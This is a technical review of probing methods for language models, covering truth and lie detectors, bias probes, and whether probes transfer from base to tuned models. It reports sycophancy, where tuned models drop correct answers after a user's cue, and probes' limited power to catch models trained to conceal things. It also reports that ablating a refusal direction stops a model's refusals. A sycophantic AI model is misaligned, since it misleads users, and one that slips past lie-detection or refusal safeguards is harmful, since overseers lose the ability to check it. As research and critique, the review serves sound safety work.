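Adding "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning but leaves nearly all its words in place. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, used negation to test probes meant to detect truth. They trained the probes on activations from a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model for true and false statements about animals, cities, companies and other topics. The probes were 81 to 83% accurate, depending on the layer, on statements of scientific fact, a topic left out of training. They were only 37 to 41% accurate on negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which is worse than guessing.

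If the negation had not affected the probes' answers, they would have scored about 18%, since nearly every right answer would have become wrong. So the negation changed some of their answers, but not as many as it should have. Levinstein and Herrmann then added the original scientific facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data. Accuracy on the negated facts rose to only 53–60%.

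They also tested contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that needs no labels. CCS trains a probe on pairs consisting of a statement and its negation. If the probe gives them the probabilities $p_+$ and $p_-$, its loss for that pair is

$$(1-p_+-p_-)^2+\min(p_+,p_-)^2.$$

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1, and the second penalises a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything. A probe that detects truth does well on this loss, but one that detects the word "not" can reach a loss of exactly zero by giving 1 to every plain statement and 0 to every negated one. At the last layer, the probe came close to this, averaging 0.968 on plain statements and 0.035 on negated ones. Accuracy across training runs was 50 to 57%. CCS includes a normalisation step that should prevent this solution, but it didn't work here.

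Even a probe that handles negation might track something other than truth. Levinstein and Herrmann list properties that a probe could have tracked and still passed their original tests, including "true and commonly believed" and "true and socially acceptable to assert". The second is a concern for attitude probes because tuned models learn a great deal about what is acceptable to say. Labels are also a problem because they usually record people's judgement of a sentence, which the model may not share.

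Later truth probes handle negation better. *Truth is Universal* reports 94% accuracy on simple true and false statements. But other shortcuts remain. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, and tested eight published probes on the answers. Many failed, especially at telling correct answers from incorrect ones by the same character. The closest case to hidden bias is a model trained to conceal something. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) built 13 such models and found that activation probes that had worked on models told to lie were much less accurate on them.

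### Matched harmful and safe statements

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, applied CCS to statements about social groups and other sensitive topics. Many of their pairs differ by a single word, as in "Black people are inferior" and "Black people are not inferior". The word "inferior" occurs in both, so it can't separate them. The word "not" doesn't reliably separate harmful statements from safe ones either, because some harmful statements are negative and some safe ones are not. In one dataset of 1,250 statements, "not" appears in 52.8% of the harmful statements and 47.5% of the safe ones, so a probe that detected only "not" would be right about 53% of the time.

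They follow each statement with "Yes" or "No" and have the probe score all four combinations. Let $s_Y$ and $s_N$ be the scores for the safe statement with "Yes" and "No", and $h_Y$ and $h_N$ those for the harmful one. Their contradiction index is

$$\text{CI}=s_Yh_Y+s_Nh_N.$$

A probe's answers to two opposite statements can be compared with the score $s_Y h_Y + s_N h_N$, where $s_Y$ and $s_N$ are the probe's "Yes" and "No" scores for one statement, and $h_Y$ and $h_N$ are those for the other. The result is high if the probe gives similar answers to both statements. If the "Yes" scores are 0.92 and 0.14 and the "No" scores are 0.08 and 0.86, the result is 0.20. If the "Yes" scores are 0.85 and 0.88 and the "No" scores are 0.15 and 0.12, it is 0.77.

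As a control, the researchers replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, which included Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, this changed the contradiction index by 0.322 on average. Switching between negated pairs and freely reworded ones changed it by only 0.073. The measure therefore depends much more on the negation than on the phrasing, which is good evidence that the probe isn't simply detecting words. However, the comparison covers only layers where the probe was at least 62.5% accurate, which were just over half the layers in the larger models.

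A probe that passes this test has to combine "not" with "inferior", which requires some information about the sentence's meaning. Passing doesn't show that the model agrees or disagrees with the sentence. In Sadiekh and colleagues' own illustration, a model that favours the safe statements has a contradiction index of 0.17 and one that favours the harmful statements has an index of 0.20, so the measure hardly distinguishes between opposite attitudes.

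Instruction-tuned models separated harmful from safe statements more accurately than base models and had lower contradiction indices. The researchers interpret this as better internal alignment, but it could equally mean that tuning makes models better at recognising harmful statements.

### A worked case with misleading wording

The clearest measurement of how much a probe depends on wording comes from *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026), a study of tool use that compares probes with text-only classifiers on both ordinary and misleading wording. The study tests whether a model's activations show what a request requires before the model starts to answer. Its probes classify requests rather than measure attitudes, using three yes-or-no questions: whether the request needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes something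 in the world, such as making a booking.

The researchers trained linear probes on 1,600 requests, using the activation at the last token of the prompt. They trained a bag-of-words classifier on the same requests, using only single words and pairs of neighbouring words. They tested both on 920 ordinary requests and on 220 whose wording suggests a wrong answer to one of the three questions. For example, one request states that a report called "Current Stock" lists 44 cables, then asks how many it lists. The title suggests a need to check live inventory, but the answer is already in the request. Joint accuracy counts a request as correct only if all three answers are right, so random guessing would score 12.5%.

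| Joint accuracy, Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary wording | Misleading wording | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on activations | 94.0% | 60.5% | −33.6 |
| Bag of words | 83.3% | 38.6% | −44.6 |
| Sentence-embedding classifier | 84.1% | 37.3% | −46.9 |

On ordinary wording, the bag-of-words classifier scores within 11 points of the probe. A paper that reported only the probe's 94.0% would therefore give little reason to believe that the activations contain information beyond the words themselves.

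On the misleading requests, the probe's accuracy fell from about 94% to about 61%. It should have fallen to about 39% if the probe had only picked up the same words as the text-only classifier, so the activations contain information about what the request requires. But misleading words should have made no difference if the probe had responded only to the requirement, so the drop suggests that wording contributes a great deal to the usual score. Three other models gave similar results, with 58 to 62% accuracy on misleading wording.

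The drop only roughly measures how much of the probe's score comes from individual words. Language models wrote and screened the misleading requests, which may be harder or more unusual in other ways, and this would lower the probe's score even if it ignored individual words. For the question about changing the world, the researchers labelled requests by their explicit verbs, so "find a hotel" counts as no change even if the user means to book one. The probe was right on 97% of the requests that targeted this question, but a verb detector could do the same. On the requests that targeted the other two questions, the probe was right on the targeted question 70% of the time and the bag of words 53%. The probe's advantage is about as large without the verb question, which makes it more convincing.

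Choo and colleagues also compared the probe with the model's own answers. When they asked Llama to classify the ordinary requests, with four examples in the prompt, its joint accuracy was 68.0%, 26 points below the probe's. They call this pattern "structured but silent" because the information is in the activations but not reliably in the answers. Studies of hidden bias make a similar argument when a probe finds an association that the model's answers don't show. But the bag-of-words classifier also beat the model's answers, by 15 points, without access to the activations. Training on 1,600 labelled examples can produce such a gap by itself, so a probe that outperforms the model's answers is not necessarily evidence of hidden knowledge.

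### Dialect and other changes of wording

Wording can also mislead studies that compare activations directly instead of training a probe. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) measured the cosine similarity between a model's activations for a text in Standard American English and for other versions of the same text. These versions were in African American English or other dialects, had random typing errors or capitals, or were translations. Similarity followed much the same curve for all of them. It was low at the start, rose quickly in the middle layers and fell again near the output.

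Similar activations don't guarantee equal treatment. At the last layer, the dialect versions had activations closer to the standard text's than almost all the other versions did. But on reasoning problems, rewriting the question in African American English lowered the models' accuracy by 3.1 percentage points, compared with 0.04 to 1.2 points for the other changes.

A logistic regression probe on the same kind of material identified the dialect of a problem from the model's activations with at least 99% accuracy in all nine models. The two versions contain different words, which a model has to process somehow, so this result is not evidence of prejudice. The probe's accuracy was still between 86 and 100% when the text was split into single characters, so that the models no longer received whole words as tokens. The probe distinguishes the dialects almost perfectly, although the earlier measure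 makes them look almost identical, and neither result predicts the models' loss of accuracy.

Yang's results for reward models, which score answers during preference tuning, show that scores for individual words can give the wrong direction of a bias. The models scored tokens found only in dialect texts higher than tokens found only in standard texts. On full problems, they scored standard English higher for algorithms and African American English higher for planning, so a measure based on single words would have missed the penalty on African American English in algorithm problems.

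### Tracing what feeds a probe

Researchers can also check whether a probe is responding to particular words rather than an attitude by tracing its score back through the model. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) did this for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. They approximated each feed-forward layer with a large set of features, only a few of which are active on any text, and calculated how much each active feature added to the probe's score. They could then look up which texts activate the features that added the most.

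In Gemma, two features in the first layer carried most of the signal for the toxicity probe. One responds to insults about people's intelligence and sanity, the other to swear words and slurs. The probe relied on offensive words even though the researchers had trained it on paired texts to separate toxic intent from keywords. For sentiment, the most informative feature was active in 87 of 100 prompts and responded almost equally to positive and negative ones. Palit and colleagues think it detects the subject matter. For a truth probe, the most informative feature responded to names of cities and countries.

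They also tested the effects of removing features. Removing those that fed only the toxicity probe cut its average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the most likely next token. Removing those that fed only the next token changed that token every time and left the probe's score almost the same. Palit and colleagues conclude that separate mechanisms represent a concept and produce the output. But part of this result follows from how they chose the features, because the first set excludes anything they had already traced to the next token. The features that fed both are more informative. Removing them lowered the toxicity score by 66 and changed the next token in 38% of prompts, so the model seems to use some of what the probe detects. This test would not detect changes in later tokens.

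### Controls on probes for social bias

Published controls of this kind seem rare for probes of social bias. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) compares its own method with a baseline probe that predicts whether a response is biased. It points out that such a probe shows only that the label can be decoded, not which parts of the model are responsible.

The closest case is probably *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which studied several kinds of bias, including social stereotypes, in Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. In a first experiment, probes distinguished "biased" prompts from control prompts with over 99% accuracy. But only the control prompts began with an instruction to think carefully and be objective. The probes worked even in early layers, where the model has done little processing, and Huang and colleagues concluded that the probes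 were detecting the instruction.

They then rewrote the prompts so that both versions contained guidance of the same form. For social bias, one version says that demographic information often provides "useful cues" about people, and the other says that it does not "reliably predict" how they behave. The probes still reached 93.9%, with the best results at layer 2 of 80 in Llama and layer 79 in Qwen. The researchers take this as evidence that the models encode social bias. But a word counter that looked for "useful cues" would score 100% on the same prompts, and one would expect a probe that detects phrases to peak at a layer as early as layer 2.

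The steering results don't show whether the probe reads an attitude or only words, either. Subtracting the learned directions reduced biased answers, but subtracting random directions did too, and the learned ones did better by only 1.6%. A direction learned for one kind of bias also worked about as well on the others. A stronger test would give every prompt the same guidance and train the probe to predict which answers will be stereotyped. It would also need a text-only classifier for comparison, since the questions might contain words that make a stereotyped answer more likely.

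## Probes trained on a base model and applied to its tuned version

To test whether tuning left an association in place, researchers can train a probe on the base model and apply it unchanged to the tuned version. They record the base model's activations for a set of items, such as countries, and fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that predict the base model's own answers about them. They then freeze the probe and apply it to the tuned model's activations for the same text:

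$$\hat y=w\cdot h_{\text{tuned}}+b.$$

The two models' activations are comparable because tuning starts from the base model's weights and often changes them very little, as when DPO left the toxic vectors in place. Each number in an activation therefore tends to play the same role in both models.

If the frozen probe predicts the tuned model's answers, then information that predicts them still lies along the old direction, though the tuned model may not use it. If the probe fails, tuning may have removed the information, moved it to another direction, or changed the answers. Training a new probe on the tuned model helps distinguish these cases because it can find information that has moved.

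### Questions that tuned models often refuse

In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) applied this design to questions such as the average IQ of people from a given country. They tested tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 2 2B and Yi 6B on 222 countries, 939 occupations, 2,282 political leaders and 1,000 made-up names, with about a dozen numerical questions for each kind of entity. The models refused 63% of the time on average. The researchers used two methods to get numbers despite the refusals, and don't treat those numbers as true.

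The activations came from a sentence that asks for nothing: "This document describes [entity]". At each layer, the researchers took the activation at the last token and fitted a ridge regression,

$$\hat w=(A^\top A+\lambda I)^{-1}A^\top y,$$

where each row of $A$ is one entity's activation and $y$ lists the elicited answers. The constant $\lambda$ penalises large weights. Without it, a regression with 3,584 weights, as in Gemma 2 9B, could fit the answers for 222 countries perfectly and predict nothing about a new one.

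They first trained and tested probes on the tuned models alone. For the IQ of countries, the predictions correlated with the elicited answers at more than 0.8. For occupations, most correlations in Gemma 2 9B were around 0.7 and some exceeded 0.9. The two smaller models did much worse, though they often reached about 0.6. Results were weaker for political leaders and made-up names. These figures are probably all a little too high, because each comes from whichever layer did best on the test data.

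The base models don't refuse, so the researchers asked them the questions directly and trained probes on their answers. On many questions, especially about countries, these probes predicted the tuned model's elicited answers about as well as probes trained on the tuned model did. They often did much worse on questions about political leaders and made-up names. In many of these cases the probe trained on the tuned model had also done badly, so the failures aren't good evidence that tuning removed anything.

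Even the successful probes were probably trained and tested on the same countries, because Shrivastava and Holtzman treat the tuned model's answers as the held-out data. A probe with thousands of weights can partly memorise the base model's answer for each country. If the two models' activations for Norway are similar, the probe will repeat the base model's answer for Norway even if it hasn't found a general direction for IQ. Testing the probe only on countries left out of its training data would rule this out.

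Some of the "refused" information was also not hidden. Among the questions about occupations, transfer worked best for the share of women and for IQ. The tuned Gemma 2 9B refused only 10% of the questions about the share of women, but 80% of those about IQ.

To test whether the tuned models use the information, the researchers had them compare 15,000 random pairs of entities for each question, for example by naming the occupation with the higher IQ. They used the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the choices into one score per entity. In Gemma 2 9B, these scores had a rank correlation above 0.7 with the output of the tuned model's probe for both the IQ of occupations and their share of women. Correlations for countries were higher on average.

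Shrivastava and Holtzman conclude that tuned models actively use the information they refuse to give. But the comparisons concern the same attribute as the original questions, and the researchers elicited them with one of the methods they used for those questions. The agreement therefore mainly shows that the models answer two versions of a question consistently. Better evidence would come from ablating the probe's direction, or from a task that never mentions IQ. The paper gives only a hypothetical example of such a task, in which a model suggests a course of study to someone who has mentioned their job.

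### What an IQ probe could detect instead

A probe for a country's supposed IQ could instead be detecting wealth or region. Information about wealth is easy to find in activations, and *Revealing economic facts* (2025) estimates economic statistics by applying linear models to them. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, cites earlier work that predicted countries' GDP and population without a language model, using only static word vectors.

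Models' answers about places also favour wealthy ones. Kerche, Zook and Graham (2026), in *The silicon gaze*, analysed 20.3 million ChatGPT queries comparing places. Euronews (2026) reports that the answers favoured wealthy Western countries on questions such as where people are "smarter". In *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased* (2024), the countries that models recommended had a median of 3.15 infant deaths per 1,000 births, compared with 14 for the countries they left out.

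An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a probe's predictions correlate with the elicited IQ answers at 0.8, the answers correlate with national wealth at 0.8, and the predictions correlate with wealth at 0.9. The correlation that remains after accounting for wealth is

$$\frac{0.8-0.8\times0.9}{\sqrt{(1-0.8^2)(1-0.9^2)}}\approx0.31.$$

Most of the probe's apparent success would then come from information about wealth. Its transfer to the tuned model would be unsurprising, because there is no reason to expect tuning to remove facts about which countries are rich. The link from wealth to intelligence would be in the probe, which learned it from the base model's answers. The tuned model might make the same link when it answers, but the frozen probe couldn't show whether it does.

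A simple control could use Shrivastava and Holtzman's questions about infant mortality, more than 90% of which Gemma 2 9B answers openly. If a base-model probe for infant mortality predicted the tuned model's IQ answers as well as the IQ probe does, there would be little reason to believe in a separate direction for IQ.

Barenholtz uses another control that would suit this case, which is to test predictions within groups. In his comparison of language models with static vectors, the language models did better mostly because they assigned places to the right country and historical figures to the right century. Within a country or century, every method ordered the items poorly. For IQ, one could subtract each region's average from both the predictions and the answers, then correlate the remainders. A probe that detects only region would score about zero.

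The models may also make up the elicited answers. A model that has to give a number for a country's IQ, for example, could base it on whatever it associates with the country, including wealth. When Shrivastava and Holtzman took activations from the eliciting prompts instead of the neutral sentence, correlations rose by more than 0.1 in nearly all cases for one of the two methods. They acknowledge that this could mean the models invent answers in response to the prompt, although they later call the improvement surprisingly small. The answers can't be entirely arbitrary, since activations from the neutral sentence predict many of them well, but this doesn't show that the model had stored them before it was asked.

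### Truth carries over better than refusal

Invented answers are less of a problem for statements that are plainly true or false. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base models with their tuned versions on such statements, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Their probe was a truth direction, the difference between the mean activations of true and false statements. They tested it on each of six topics after training it on the other five. The table shows the probe's accuracy on the tuned Llama.

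| Topic | Tuned model's own probe | Base model's probe |
|---|---|---|
| Cities and their countries | 94.7% | 95.9% |
| Spanish translations | 95.2% | 98.9% |
| Inventors' home countries | 88.7% | 92.2% |
| Classes of animals | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| Chemical symbols | 96.2% | 95.1% |
| Scientific facts | 82.5% | 80.9% |

The base model's direction also worked for steering the tuned model. On a scale where 1 means steering completely reversed the tuned model's "TRUE" or "FALSE" answers, the base model's direction scored 0.66 to 0.90 and the tuned model's own direction scored 0.62 to 0.88. The tuned model's answers therefore still depend on the base model's direction.

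The refusal direction, the difference between mean activations for harmful and harmless requests, mostly did not transfer from the base model to the tuned one. The tuned Llama refused 98% of harmful requests. Ablating its own refusal direction lowered this to 1%, but ablating the base model's direction lowered it only to 95%. Adding its own direction made it refuse every harmless request, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8%.

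Part of this mismatch may come from the method, because in Llama, Du and colleagues took the base direction from the fourth-last token of the prompt and the tuned direction from the last. However, they used the last token for both in Gemma 2 9B and got a similar result. Ablating the tuned model's direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 0%, while ablating the base model's direction cut them only to 87%. The small Qwen 1.5 0.5B is an exception. Ablating the base direction cut its refusals from 85% to 13%, close to the 4% reached with the tuned direction, although the paper counts this as a failed transfer.

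Du and colleagues also studied where the models store facts. They took an activation from a true statement, inserted it at the same position in a false one, and measured how much more likely the model became to answer "TRUE". In Llama, the maps of which layers and words mattered correlated at 0.98 or higher between the base and tuned models. These correlations overstate the similarity somewhat, because the researchers had set all values in the lower half of the range to zero. Inserting activations from the base model into the tuned one nearly always worked, but the reverse often failed. The tuned model can evidently still use the old representations of facts but has also developed new ones that the base model can't use. A probe trained on the base model could miss the new representations.

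Some neurons make a model's probabilities more or less extreme without changing which word ranks first. In a comparison of base and tuned models, at least eight of the ten such neurons picked in each base model were also among the ten picked in its tuned version, so these neurons probably don't explain why tuned models differ from their base models in confidence.

A stereotype about a group is probably more like a fact than like refusal, since a model learns it from its original training text and learns not to express it mostly from tuning. A probe for the stereotype might therefore transfer even if a direction for withholding it does not, but Du and colleagues didn't test any stereotypes.

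### Rotated or erased

A frozen probe can also fail when the tuned model has kept all the information. Suppose the base model stores gender in the first number of an activation and the tuned model stores it in the second. A frozen probe that uses only the first number finds nothing, so gender looks erased, but a new probe trained on the tuned model would recover it completely. This example is a 90° rotation, and smaller rotations do less damage. If two classes form round clouds of equal size and the direction between their centers rotates by an angle $\theta$, the frozen probe keeps a share $\cos\theta$ of the distance between them, which is 87% at 30°.

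In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) measured both the rotation and the loss. He trained probes on four base models to separate harmful requests from harmless ones that contain alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?". Each score below is an AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one.

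| Base model | Rotation after instruction tuning | Base probe on base model | Base probe on tuned model | New probe on tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 33.6° | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.2° | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 17.4° | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 17.1° | 0.931 | 0.937 | 0.947 |

The frozen probes lost almost no performance and sometimes improved. They also worked after distillation, in which developers train the base model on a stronger model's written reasoning, although this rotated the direction by 31 to 35°. Directions for unrelated properties rotated by similar amounts, so rotation alone isn't a sign that training targeted a particular concept.

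However, successful transfer doesn't rule out the possibility that a probe only detects words. Such a probe should also transfer very well, because both models receive the same words. Tsatsos therefore trained classifiers on the text alone, and the best scored 0.728, well below the probes. On a second set of requests, the probes' lead shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20, and the probes flagged 29 to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. Shrivastava and Holtzman don't report comparing probes with text-only classifiers for countries or occupations.

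Other probes do stop working after further training. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found that frozen probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps, although the activations still contained the information. Dingeto repaired the probes by fitting a linear map with an offset from one version's activations to the other's. Fitting the map required only the two versions' activations on the same texts, without labels, and the map restored the probes in all nine cases. A pure rotation recovered only about half of the lost performance, so the training had also stretched or skewed the activation space.

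The prompts used to fit such a map have to include the relevant kind of text. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, carried directions between models with maps fitted to unlabelled prompts. When the prompts were all ordinary questions, a carried refusal direction was 54% as effective as the target model's own. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts raised this to 102%. With suitable prompts, probes for sentiment and for correct answers to one set of questions also kept 93 to 101% of their effect between base and tuned models. For a stereotype, the prompts would presumably need to include sentences about the groups in question. If a probe still failed after being carried over with such a map, that would be better evidence of erasure than the failure of a frozen probe.

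Correlation and AUC are also unchanged by any shift that affects all items equally. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that after some updates, a new probe separated the classes as well as before, but the old probe's threshold gave the wrong rate of false alarms. A frozen probe might therefore rank occupations from male to female correctly in a tuned model but classify some of them on the wrong side.

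### The place in the prompt

Whether a probe transfers can also depend on which token's activations it reads. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) trained probes on six base models to tell whether a person or an AI had written a German text. He measured the separation between the two classes' scores in standard deviations. Probes that read activations from the text itself transferred almost perfectly to the tuned versions. On short chat messages, where these probes had the most room to get worse, the separation was between 1.3 and 2.5, and transfer reduced it by at most 0.16. At the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, transfer reduced the separation in the upper layers by an average of 0.7 to 1.9.

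Laubrock then swapped activations between the base and fine-tuned versions of two models, OLMo 2 and Apertus. Halfway through the network, swapping the activations for the text barely changed how well the models' answers separated the two kinds of author, but swapping the activations for the question that followed transferred the full difference between the versions. Fine-tuning had mostly changed how the models used the information, though in Apertus the lower layers' activations for the text also contributed.

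Shrivastava and Holtzman's neutral sentence contains no question, so the activations it produces are more like those from Laubrock's texts than those the model has when it is about to answer a question. Their probes would probably transfer well even if tuning had thoroughly changed how the model answers questions about IQ. A more informative test would also apply the probe at the last token of a question about the country.

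### Biases that appear after tuning

The design assumes that the base model already has the bias, which isn't always true. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied cases in which an irrelevant cue, such as a user's suggestion that the answer is C, makes a model abandon a correct answer. In four of five model families, the base model did this only 0.2 to 4% as often as the tuned model.

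A base model might still represent such a bias without acting on it. To test this, the researchers gave the base models the same prompts and trained probes to predict when the tuned model would give in. As a control, they repeated this on prompts without the cue, since the tuned model might simply give in on harder questions. In those four families, the cue improved the probes' AUC by only 0.01 to 0.09. The directions in the base and tuned models were also nearly unrelated, with cosine similarities of 0.04 to 0.10. Qwen 2.5 was the exception, because its base model gave in more often than the tuned one.

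Base models have far more opportunity to learn social stereotypes from their training text than to learn to give in to a user's suggestion. But tuning could also add attitudes toward groups, for example by overcorrecting a stereotype until the model favours the group it used to disparage. A probe trained only on the base model's answers could miss such an attitude, or its readings could look as though the old stereotype had only faded.

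## Race and color inside Llama 3 before and after tuning

Tuning can change what a model represents as well as how it answers. For example, Gupta and colleagues estimate that tuning made the direction for giving in to irrelevant cues three to five times stronger. By contrast, in *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared base and tuned versions of Llama 3 and concluded that the tuned model is less likely to represent the words "black" and "white" as races and more likely to represent them as colors. In their view, this makes stereotyped answers more common, because safety training has no effect on an answer if the model hasn't represented race. Two of the co-authors, Xuechunzi Bai and Valentin Hofmann, led the earlier studies of word association and dialect, so this paper is not independent support for them.

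### Matched direct and indirect prompts

The behavioural experiment tests two versions of Llama 3 70B on the same two kinds of prompt. An implicit prompt gives the model two words, such as "wallet" and "revolver", and tells it to label one "black" and the other "white". The matching explicit prompt asks whether it agrees that black is more related to "revolver" and white to "wallet". Sun and colleagues kept the paired prompts similar in length, word order and phrasing, and wrote several variants of each, 9,232 prompts in all. The words come from stereotypes of Black people as bad, guilty or armed.

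| Answers that link "black" with the negative word | Base model | Tuned model | Unbiased value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit prompts | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Implicit prompts | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

The tuned model's implicit score was only 38.5% when names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced "black" and "white". The score was 93.6% when the prompt began "Consider black and white purely as colors", almost the same as without that sentence. Sun and colleagues infer that the tuned model already treats the two words as colors in the ordinary implicit prompts.

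The increase from 64.1% to 91.4% doesn't necessarily mean that the association grew stronger. The researchers always took the model's most probable answer, which exaggerates slight preferences. Both of the base model's scores are fairly close to 50%, which would be expected if many of its answers depended on irrelevant details such as word order. If 66% of its implicit answers were arbitrary and the other 34% followed the tuned model's pattern, its score would be 0.66 × 50% + 0.34 × 91.4%, or 64.1%. In that case, tuning might only have taught the model to follow the instructions more consistently.

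The score for names, 38.5%, is also hard to interpret because it is below 50%. The model may have given the negative word to the white name more often than to the Black one. But the measure counts every response except a biased answer as zero, so a model that refused 23% of the prompts and split the rest evenly would also score 38.5%.

The prompts aren't perfectly matched, either. One explicit variant refers to "black people" and "white people", while its implicit counterpart has only "black" and "white". Some explicit prompts therefore make it clear that the topic is race, which could contribute to the difference between the two scores.

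### Placing one prompt's activation in another

To find out how the model represents the two words, Sun and colleagues used activation patching in an unusual way, with the answer serving as a readout of an activation copied from another prompt:

1. Ask the model "What does something refer to? Choose one: race or color" and record the probability of each answer. "Something" is a placeholder, chosen because it made the two probabilities nearly equal.
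2. Run one of the bias prompts and save the activation for "black" or "white" at one layer.
3. Ask the question again, but replace the placeholder's activation at layer 2 with the saved one.
4. Record how much the two probabilities change, and repeat with activations from every other layer.

The race-blind score is the difference between the average changes:

$$r_{\text{blind}}=\Delta P_{\text{color}}-\Delta P_{\text{race}}.$$

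If patching raises the probability of "color" from 0.40 to 0.52 and lowers that of "race" from 0.40 to 0.33, the score is 0.12 + 0.07, or 0.19. The score is positive when the activation shifts the answer toward color and negative when it shifts the answer toward race. The scores below are for the smaller Llama 3 8B.

| Labels in the prompt | Base, implicit | Base, explicit | Tuned, implicit | Tuned, explicit |
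|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white" | −0.022 | −0.051 | 0.188 | 0.005 |
| Names that suggest race | −0.038 | −0.042 | −0.345 | −0.334 |
| "Black" and "white", purely as colors | −0.022 | −0.030 | 0.189 | 0.096 |

The tuned model's scores fit the explanation well. In implicit prompts, the ordinary words score almost exactly the same as words that the prompt defines as colors. In explicit prompts, the ordinary words are balanced between race and color. The names show that the method can detect race in this model.

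The base model fails the same check. Names such as DeShawn score −0.038, hardly different from the −0.022 for words that the prompt defines as colors. Sun and colleagues take the near-zero scores to mean that the base model represents race and color about equally. But the base model hasn't been trained to answer questions, so it may give much the same answer whatever activation they insert. The data therefore don't establish that tuning changed the representation of "black" and "white".

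Answer format is a problem here again, because the method measures activations through a multiple-choice question that the model has to understand. One solution would be to insert the base model's activations into the tuned model when it is asked the question, so that the same model answers in both cases. This should be feasible, since Du and colleagues found that tuned models could nearly always use a base model's activations for facts.

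Sun and colleagues also compared the scores layer by layer. In the tuned model, the scores for the ordinary words correlated at 0.944 with those for the words defined as colors and at −0.245 with those for names. But the first two conditions share the words "black" and "white," so some of this contrast would appear however the model interpreted them. A fairer comparison would include implicit prompts that define these words as races.

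According to the paper's introduction, tuned models are 52.2% less likely to interpret the words as referring to race in ambiguous contexts. This figure equals the difference between two of the tuned model's scores, 0.188 and −0.334, so it may not be a comparison with the base model.

### Open-ended readouts

The researchers also used SelfIE, which inserts an activation into a prompt that asks the model to explain it in its own words rather than choose from fixed options. They sorted the explanations into ones about race, ones about color and meaningless ones. For implicit prompts, the tuned model produced an average of 24.75 explanations about race, 74% fewer than the base model's 96.44. The published examples come from the 70B models, which ties this evidence more directly to the behavioural results.

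However, each model explains its own activations. If tuning makes a model less likely to mention race in anything it writes, it will produce fewer explanations about race even if the activations are unchanged. The results for explicit prompts give some reason to suspect this, because the tuned model also produced 60% fewer explanations about race there (51.89 compared with 129.64), even though Sun and colleagues argue that it does represent race in those prompts. As with patching, having one model explain both sets of activations would help.

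### Adding the racial sense

If the tuned model gives biased answers because it doesn't represent race, making it represent race should reduce the bias. Sun and colleagues tested this on the tuned 8B model in two ways. In the first, they saved the activations for "black" and "white" from the phrase "Race: black and white" and used them to replace the activations for the same words in implicit prompts, across ten consecutive layers. Average implicit bias fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. The association with weapons fell most, from 90% to 57.5%, while guilt fell from 100% to 82.5%. Each association was tested on 40 prompts, so for guilt the model changed its answer on seven.

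The replacement worked best in early layers and had little or no effect after layer 18. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model needs to represent race early. But later replacement might fail for almost any property of a word, because by then the model has copied information from the word to the position where it forms its answer. Laubrock's swaps between models had a similar result.

The paper reports no control replacement, such as activations from "Color: black and white" or from an unrelated sentence. Replacing an activation also discards whatever the model has added to it from the original prompt. That loss alone could push the score from 97.3% toward 50%, which would be consistent with the observed 71.2%. If activations from the color phrase left the score at 97.3%, the racial content would be a much more convincing explanation for the drop.

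In the second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 431 examples using LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added weights. Training only the first 20 layers reduced implicit bias from 97.3% to 42.4%, while training only the last 12 reduced it to 58.7%. Early-layer training also reduced explicit bias from 61.1% to 11.5%, and biased answers on BBQ, a standard question-answering test, from 46.5% to 26.4%. The share of responses without a clear answer rose from 0.7% to 3.7%, compared with 17.4% after training the late layers. (The paper's introduction credits the replaced activations with a 54.9% reduction, but in the results that number belongs to fine-tuning.)

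These effects are much larger, but the training examples contain more than the racial sense of the two words. One example pairs a question about whether "white and black" receive the same consideration at work with a target answer that describes unequal treatment due to corporate bias. The model could therefore have learned to associate the words with discrimination as well as race. Training on neutral sentences about race, such as population statistics, would help separate the two associations.

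### Does representing race trigger safety behaviour?

Sun and colleagues propose that representing race activates "safety guardrails", which then suppress the stereotype. They infer this from the model's answers and do not measure the guardrails. Researchers could test the idea more directly by finding a direction in the activations for refusing or for avoiding stereotypes, then checking whether it becomes more active when the prompt contains names or when they insert the racial activations.

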